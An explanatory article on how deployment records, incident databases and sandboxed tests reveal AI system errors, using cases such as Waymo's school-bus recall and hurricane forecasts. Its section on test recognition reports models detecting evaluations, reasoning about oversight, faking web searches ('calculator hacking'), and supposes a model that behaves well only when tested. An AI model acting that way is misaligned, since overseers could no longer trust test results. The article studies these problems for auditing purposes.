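# Deployment feedback and incident data as checks on AI systems

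## How an AI error becomes evidence

Some of the mistakes an AI system makes in use leave a record, such as a complaint, a traffic ticket or a market forecast that turns out to be wrong. *Deployment evidence* is any record of how an AI system behaved in real use, or of what followed from its outputs. Developers, regulators and outside auditors collect it to find errors that pre-release tests missed. They always miss some errors, because an error is recorded only if it has an effect that somebody sees, recognises and reports. Some errors are far more likely than others to meet these conditions.

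On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came out of a side street in Atlanta where a school bus was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near the students, and drove away along the full length of its left side. That month a local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025), and in October the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation. The opening form, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one failure report from the media and none from the manufacturer. Based on its talks with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the company's cars were covering each week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that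 similar incidents had happened before.

The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own buses. It found 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. Waymo's engineers had meanwhile seen a rise in such events and found a cause, which the company described in its recall filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The events caused no injuries, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November.

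### The terms

*Deployment* begins when somebody puts a system into at least partial working operation, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A *verdict* is an outcome in the world that shows whether an output was right or wrong, and that neither the system nor its developer produced. In Atlanta, the verdict was that the bus's stop arm was still out when the car went past, whatever the car's software had determined.

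An *audit channel* is a route by which evidence of a system's errors reaches someone who can judge the system. Evidence of Waymo's mistake came through at least four channels: a television report, traffic citations (12 by mid-November), the district's cameras and the company's own monitoring of its fleet. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident, in effect asking which channels work.

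An *incident* is an event that implicates an AI system in harm. A *near miss* could have caused harm but did not, and definitions differ on whether it counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near misses, while the EU's AI Act counts mainly harm that has occurred. No Waymo car hit anyone in the school-bus episode, so under a definition that requires harm, the episode might contain no incidents.

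A *systematic failure* is an error that recurs under the same conditions because of how the system was built or trained. Waymo's failure was systematic because every car running that release could make the same mistake at the next bus it encountered. The AI Incident Database uses the related term "variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as an event with causes, harms and system characteristics similar to those of an incident already in the database.

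*Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Miles driven are a poor measure of it in this case, because a car driving at midnight won't encounter a school bus. NHTSA asked for a better measure, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

### Continuous data and single reports

Some deployment evidence is continuous outcome data, which means somebody records the same quantity across all uses of a system or a sample of them. Waymo's engineers were using such data when they noticed that their cars were passing buses more often. Because the data cover uses that went well as well as those that went badly, they can be used to calculate a rate and see whether it changes after a software release. Their weakness is that people learn from them only what they thought to check. Austin's buses had cameras running from the start of the school year,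 yet the district reviewed the footage for Waymo cars only after the news from Atlanta.

The rest comes as reports of single events, such as the television video or a citation. A single report cannot show how often a failure occurs, but it can reveal one that nobody had planned to measure, and it often includes enough detail to start an investigation. These reports are still useful alongside automated monitoring. In a 2025 analysis of production incidents in cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

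The two kinds of evidence can also disagree, as they did after Waymo's fix. The company believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin district's cameras kept recording violations, and by late January it had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, St-Pierre reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). How reassuring that is depends on what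 has to happen before a citation is issued.

### From the error to the record

Four things have to happen. The error occurs; it has a visible effect; somebody notices the effect and recognises it as an AI error; and that person reports it to a channel that keeps a record. If $N$ is the exposure, the expected number of recorded cases is

$$R = N \times p_{\text{occurs}} \times p_{\text{visible}} \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{reported}}$$

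Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so $p_{\text{noticed}}$ is the share of *visible* errors that somebody recognises.

Consider two invented failures of one system over a million uses. The percentages give the share that survives each step.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures that occur | 10,000 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Failures with a visible effect | 2,000 (20%) | 1,000 (100%) |
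| Failures that someone notices as AI errors | 200 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| Failures that someone reports | 10 (5%) | 100 (20%) |

Failure A happens ten times as often as failure B, but anyone who ranks them by number of reports will think B is ten times the larger problem. This hundredfold error comes entirely from the last three steps, because only one in a thousand A failures gets through them to the record, compared with one in ten B failures.

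An empty record can be just as misleading. If a failure C is as hard to see as A but occurs only once in 10,000 uses, it happens 100 times in the million uses. The expected number of reports is 0.1, so there is about a 90% chance that nobody reports it.

It is also hard to estimate how often a failure occurs from the number of reports. If an auditor knows each of A's last three probabilities only to within a factor of two, the estimate of how often A occurs could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction. Random variation in a count as small as ten adds further uncertainty.

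The school-bus failure resembles B because it happened in daylight, in front of cameras, and a car with nobody at the wheel is easy to recognise. Machine translation is closer to A, because people who rely on it mostly cannot read the original and so have little chance of spotting a mistake. In one famous case, a translation system turned a man's "good morning" into "attack them", and the error came to light only after police arrested him. McGregor (2020) uses this case as an example in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*.

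Whether something counts as an AI error can be a matter of judgement. On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The school district saw this as another Waymo violation, but for someone auditing the driving software it is at least partly a human mistake, and it does not look like the fault that Waymo described in its recall.

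The chance that an error is found and reported can also change while the system stays the same. One broadcast in Atlanta led a school district in another state to search its footage, and the number of known cases jumped. Known cases can also fall. Waymo's months without a citation may well mean that its cars have improved, but schools also close for the summer, which reduces exposure, and a citation is issued only if someone passes the evidence to the authorities and they act on it. Counts of the buses the cars met and the buses they passed would be much better evidence of whether the cars have improved.

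The formula simplifies by assuming that each error yields at most one record and that each record stands for a real error. In practice, people blame AI systems for things the systems did not do, and several reports can describe one event. Conversely, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives a whole malware campaign a single record, however many victims it had. Its compilers warn that their counts "track who publishes", with one independent research site supplying the largest block of cases, and they decline to use the counts to estimate how common any failure is.

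In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make the same argument with fewer terms. They write that raw incident counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely systems are deployed and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. They compare the problem to epidemiology, where investigators also face a population of unknown size and patchy reporting, and routinely separate exposure from the rate of harm.

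### Where the practice came from

The model for incident reporting comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash prompted calls for voluntary, confidential safety reporting, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The investigation found that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the mountain at the same place on the same approach, as NASA later recounted in a safety bulletin. The crew reported the danger through United's new internal programme for anonymous reports, but the warning did not reach TWA. In August 1975 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration signed the agreement behind the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects such reports from across the industry.

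The US Food and Drug Administration similarly collects data on the adverse effects of drugs already on the market. Software engineers developed monitoring separately. By 2008, Rao and colleagues write, they were converging on "DevOps", which builds automated checks into every stage of a program's life. "MLOps" later extended automated monitoring to machine-learning systems. Most continuous data on AI systems comes from this software tradition, while the incident databases descend from aviation practice.

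The first AI incident database began as an attempt to copy the aviation archive. Sean McGregor, an engineer, started work on it in late 2018 as a searchable replacement for the lists of AI failures that individuals had been keeping in shared documents. By the time of his 2020 paper, it held more than 1,000 reports. McGregor noted that deaths per passenger mile in air travel had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and gave part of the credit to the industry's habit of studying its failures. He acknowledged that the analogy is limited. Aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, but people use AI for almost anything, so a database of AI failures has to handle kinds of events that its designers did not foresee.

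The larger hope, that companies and governments would contribute their own records, has mostly not come true. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor blames liability, because a company that records the harm its product did may be creating evidence for a plaintiff. Many companies do keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, so they notice many problems, but little of this information reaches anyone outside the company.

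### How mature the methods are

NIST's AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest survey of the field. It draws on three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and a review of 87 papers. It concludes that best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology for monitoring deployed AI are still "nascent". The report records what practitioners and researchers consider missing, but does not test any monitoring method. It sorts the material into six categories, each with its own question and obstacles.

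| Category | Question | An obstacle that practitioners or researchers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Good reference answers are missing |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs sit scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Users ignore surveys, or only unhappy ones reply |
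| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Incident logs miss harm that is spread thinly over many people |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. When a Waymo car passes a school bus, the failure involves both functionality and compliance, and on 12 January it also involved human factors. Incident monitoring is relevant to all six categories, but one workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage".

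The obstacle in the first row is the most fundamental. Dolin and colleagues, whom the NIST authors cite, describe the true labels for a deployed system's outputs as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A school bus's extended stop arm makes an error clear immediately, but most AI outputs have no such definite check. Without one, a monitor can show that a system's behaviour has changed but not whether it has become worse.

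## How real use differs from a sandboxed test

Whoever writes a test decides in advance what counts as a right answer, so a test can provide the definite check that most live outputs lack. A *sandboxed evaluation* is a test in a controlled environment, where nothing the system does should affect the world outside. Most testing before release takes this form. Rao and colleagues consider such tests valuable but inherently limited, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input and a controlled environment leaves out the variety of real interactions. Test results can differ from real use through several separate mechanisms, some of which make a system look better than it is and others worse.

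### Which inputs the test contains

A test contains only the inputs that somebody thought to write or collect. After its release, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a web search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe this "calculator hacking" as the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. Someone would have had to imagine this behavior to write a test for it. *Live traffic*, the requests and responses of a system in actual use, contains such surprises even if nobody foresaw them, although somebody still has to find them.

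Even a test with the right kinds of input usually has them in the wrong proportions. Test designers favour hard prompts because easy ones rarely produce a failure. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5 responded unsafely to 5.4% of the prompts about sexual content, but in live traffic only about 0.07% of its responses contained disallowed sexual content. The two rates shouldn't be expected to match, but one might hope they would rise and fall together.

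Changes in test results from one model to the next often did not match changes in the rate of unsafe responses in live use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe responses to the test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the live rate for extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, although neither model failed on any of the extremism test prompts. At rates this low, the counts are small. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparisons, and the test results changed in the same direction in seven of them. In three of the other six, neither model failed on any test prompt.

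The live figures also have limits. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They used a model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the *grader*, the person or system that labels outputs as failures.

### Whether the model can recognise a test

A test result predicts real behaviour only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's live conversations with its behaviour in a range of traditional tests, including tests of scheming, coding problems and mathematics questions. They used three measures:

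- *Evaluation detection.* A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the full record of a conversation or task and classifies it as a test or as real use.
- *Verbalised awareness.* A monitor checks the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for explicit statements that someone is testing its alignment.
- *Metagaming.* Another monitor looks for any reasoning about oversight, such as what an evaluator might like or whether misbehaviour will be caught.

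| Measure | Live conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning refers to oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector seems to have relied mainly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It wrongly labelled 5.38% of live conversations as tests, largely because users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, and such conversations resemble tests. When OpenAI replayed real conversations through a model to forecast failure rates, the detector labelled only 5.1% of the results as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The cues therefore come mostly from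 artificial prompts, and using realistic prompts removes them.

The detector was told to look for a test and the model doing the task was not, so the detector's near-perfect score does not mean that GPT-5.2 knew it was in a test almost every time. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat unprompted remarks about testing as a lower bound on awareness and prompted detection as closer to an upper bound. For OpenAI's alignment tests, this puts awareness somewhere between a few per cent of cases and nearly all of them.

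The upper end of that range would be serious. Suppose a model recognized tests as accurately as the detector and behaved well only when it concluded that it was being tested. It would pass about 99% of its tests and could misbehave in about 95% of live conversations.

Other measurements confirm that models can recognise tests but show a less extreme contrast. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge records from 13 benchmarks and from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

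Li and colleagues also found that such scores depend on the method. A fixed set of questions can lower a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model. Scores also depend on which model wrote the records, because those written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. OpenAI's comparison avoids this second problem because GPT-5.2 produced all the records in it.

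It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, simulations would understate the danger of real robots. But the model may be more suspicious when a hazard is obvious, and obvious hazards are easier to avoid. Suspicion can also make a model act less safely. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

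Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of its Claude Sonnet 5 model reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. In some earlier cases, testers did not trust their results enough to use them. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said that it recognised the tests, which used scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

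Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but the scenarios still fall well short of real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues studied audits in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the environment while a second model, the one being tested, responds. They showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time. When the auditor revised each step using criticism from a copy of the tested model, these figures rose to 26% and 6%.

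The more realistic audits also found different failures. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm embedded in routine work. In the original audits, the harm was stated openly and the model refused. An artificial scenario can therefore mislead an auditor about which failures to expect, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

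### The people who use the output

In many tests, the model answers a written question directly. In real use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), an Oxford-led team, measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home.

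When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these people at choosing care and better at naming conditions.

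The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases in conversation with users, partly because users left things out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, users often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. Small differences in wording could matter too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

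Tests without human users did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on relevant questions from medical licensing exams while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on a scenario were unrelated to real people's scores. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise called a test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

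The medical study is itself a controlled experiment, with paid participants who did not have the symptoms they asked about. Its data come from August to October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced the three it used. No one appears to have directly repeated the study with current models.

Studies of trained users have been more encouraging. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those using a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors benefited but also made a new kind of error, false reliance. The effect of adding a person evidently depends heavily on who that person is, so an auditor should be wary of applying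 a result from doctors to the public, or the reverse.

People also decide whether an output is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, counts a patch (a proposed change to a program) as correct if it passes automated tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, compared this standard with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions.

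METR made that adjustment by having the maintainers also review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval therefore scores 50%. The models' adjusted maintainer scores averaged 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but rejected others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

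METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The 68% figure is also a reason for caution about deployment evidence, because it means that maintainers' decisions are noisy. An auditor who counted every rejected patch as an AI error would include some that another reviewer would have accepted.

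### Tools and outside systems that change

An AI agent working on a program can make hundreds of tool calls, many of which read or alter files, websites and other services. Williams and colleagues write that testers may be unable to recreate the exact state of all these systems, but that connecting an unreleased model to the real ones could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. A sandbox where every tool works perfectly would also hide some failures, because unexpected tool errors often cause misbehaviour.

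One solution is to have another model imitate the tools. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge model saw a real and an imitated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. So a sandbox can imitate tools realistically, at least to that judge, but it needs records that outside testers rarely have.

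Small differences between the test environment and the live product can cause large errors in a test's predictions. OpenAI predicted from replayed conversations that 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses would involve calculator hacking, but the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to the environment. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate responses, which they have since fixed.

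The live product also changes. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single GPT-5-series model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during this time. Test results apply to the conditions on the day of the test, which may soon change.

### How many trials there are

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent trials is

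$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A test of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce one such failure a day on average. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its replay method at about one in 200,000 messages, and says it still needs adversarial tests for anything rarer.

A small test can miss rare failures that add up in real use. If a system has no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about three in 1,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

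Live use includes many more conversations than a sandboxed test, but many of its failures go unrecorded, for the reasons given in the previous section. A sandboxed test can partly make up for its small size by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a failure is extremely rare overall but happens in one of every 100 conversations about a particular drug. A thousand test conversations about that drug would produce about ten cases. To work out how often the failure happens in live use, the tester would also need to know how often people ask about the drug.

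### What a sandbox does better

In a sandbox, a tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) used 115,200 calls to eight models to test whether a patient's phrasing affects the diagnosis. This would be hard to settle with live traffic, because patients who write formally may also differ from those who do not in age, education and illness. But every message in the study included a chief complaint and a history of the illness, so the study could detect an effect of style but not of the omissions that caused so much trouble for the users in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

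Sandboxes also have known right answers. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each of Bean and colleagues' scenarios. In real use, a patient who wrongly stays at home may recover and never find out that the advice was bad. An answer key can be wrong, though. METR's maintainers rejected patches that the automated tests had accepted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from real projects can also be too strict, because they were written to check one specific change and not every valid solution.

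The case for sandboxed testing is strongest for dangerous behaviour, because nobody should have to wait for a real victim to learn whether a model will attempt blackmail or whether a robot will follow a hazardous instruction. But these are also the tests in which the greatest concern is that the model will recognise it is being tested. In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 62–76% of samples. A bad result in such a test is still a reason to investigate, but a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the model could not tell the test from real use.

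| Question | Better evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a known failure occur in ordinary use? | Deployment | Tests over-represent hard inputs |
| Is there a failure that nobody foresaw? | Deployment | Users send inputs that testers did not imagine |
| Does the model behave well when nothing looks like a test? | Deployment | Artificial prompts contain cues |
| Do people get good results with the system? | Deployment, or a trial with real users | Simulated users predict real ones poorly |
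| Does the system cope with changing tools and data? | Deployment | A sandbox freezes or imitates them |
| Does one factor, such as wording, change the output? | Sandbox | The tester can hold everything else constant |
| Is the output right when the real outcome stays hidden? | Sandbox | The tester has an answer key |
| What does the system do in a rare and dangerous situation? | Sandbox | The tester can create the situation without victims |
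| Which of two unreleased models does better on the same task? | Sandbox | Neither has a record in live use |

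## Choosing an outcome that can check the system

Live use gives better evidence than a sandbox only if a real-world outcome shows which outputs were wrong. An auditor can often choose among several outcomes, such as a measurement, a court ruling or a profit, and some expose errors far faster and more reliably than others.

### What makes a good verdict

The outcome used to check a system should be independent of the system and its developer. If the developer decides which outputs count as failures, or if the system's output can change the outcome, a good score is weak evidence that the system works. For example, a medical alert may prompt treatment that prevents the illness it predicted.

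The outcome should also be known quickly. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a result that takes two years will be about a system that hardly anyone still uses.

Low noise matters for a similar reason. Noise is variation in the outcome that has nothing to do with the quality of the output. Suppose a system beats some benchmark by $d$ on average, while single results vary around that average with standard deviation $s$. After $n$ independent cases, the evidence that the system is really better has a strength of about

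$$t = \frac{d}{s}\sqrt{n}$$

This is the t-statistic, and researchers commonly treat a value of 2 as the point where chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Because the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of cases, an outcome with twice the noise needs four times as many cases to reach the same value.

An outcome can be clearly attributed to an AI system when little else comes between the system's output and that outcome. If a person edits the output, a second program acts on it and the economy changes, any of them could have caused a bad result. Checks also differ in how well they cover ordinary cases. Some produce a result for every use, others only when somebody complains or sues, and user ratings come only from the few people who leave them.

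A good check also resists gaming, meaning that a system or its developer cannot raise the score without doing the work better. Even a fully independent check can be gamed. For example, an examiner who has never met the students may set an exam whose answers are already on the internet.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather comes close to meeting all six conditions. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position and wind speed of each Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct the path each storm took, the "best track", and measure how far each forecast was from it. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) scored Google DeepMind's AI model this way for the 2025 season. They compared models only on the same storms and forecast times, so no model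 could score better by skipping difficult storms.

| Average track error, Atlantic 2025 (nautical miles) | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5, a simple baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| GFS, the US global physics model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Official NHC forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
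| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 59 |

CLIPER5 uses only the habits of past storms and the present storm's own motion, and no information about the current atmosphere. Its errors therefore show how difficult the season was. The NHC defines a forecast's skill as its percentage improvement on this baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_{\text{baseline}} - e_{\text{forecast}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}$$

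At 48 hours, DeepMind's skill was $100 \times (191.0 - 41.4)/191.0$, or 78%, and that of the official forecast was 74%. An auditor of any system would do well to use a baseline in the same way, because without one it is easy to mistake an easy year for a better model.

The 170 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number implies, because forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way. The Atlantic had only 13 named storms, and the comparison leaves out the first two because the DeepMind model was not yet available. In the eastern Pacific, a second sample, DeepMind and the NHC were level at 24 hours. At five days DeepMind's average error there was 87.3 nautical miles, against 111.9 for the NHC, whereas in the Atlantic DeepMind was slightly behind. DeepMind led at two and three days in both oceans, so that lead is the safer conclusion.

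The official forecast's accuracy is also a little hard to attribute. In 2025 NHC forecasters began using AI models as guidance, after what the National Weather Service describes as thorough testing with partners, so some of that accuracy may come from the model the forecast is being compared with.

The choice of comparison also affects how large an improvement looks. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) advertises forecasts that can give an extra day of warning. In the 2025 Atlantic figures, DeepMind's error at 72 hours was about the same as the GFS model's at 38 hours, a gain of more than a day, but also about the same as the official forecast's at 63 hours, a gain of only nine hours.

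In preliminary figures for the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's storm track forecasts were more accurate than all other public guidance in the Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly predicted Hurricane Isaias's path towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence on its own, but this result is consistent with the season's averages. These results don't measure how well other AI models perform, and *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes large differences between AI forecasts of that storm.

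Even this check misses some failures. A 40-mile track error over empty ocean counts the same as one that leads the wrong city to evacuate. A model can also predict a storm's track well but its strength poorly. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's wind-speed error at 48 hours was 11.5 knots, compared with 10.3 for the official forecast. And the NHC scores a forecast only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the time the forecast was for, so these tables don't penalize a model for predicting that a storm will last two days longer than it does.

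### Questions with a date

Forecasts about politics or economics can get a similar check if the question has a closing date and a definite answer. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a forecast probability $q$ and an outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

$$B = (q - o)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. If the true chance really is 80%, the expected score is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 100% can expect 0.20. More generally, if the true chance is $p$, the expected score is

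$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term reflects unavoidable chance and the second is the penalty for being wrong, so it is best to report the probability one believes.

ForecastBench, a running competition between AI systems, uses an adjusted version of this score. It takes some questions from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, and generates the rest automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. By July 2026 the best AI systems had likely matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test for a difference between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The values for the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.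 These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it.

The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare them with AI systems. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises a further problem. It comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result. New AI entries arrive every two weeks, and with enough of them, one will beat the superforecasters' score by luck. If each of 20 independent entries had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be 64%. Something like this may have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. Three had dropped back by April as more questions resolved, according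 to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. But by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that board, which is harder to attribute to luck.

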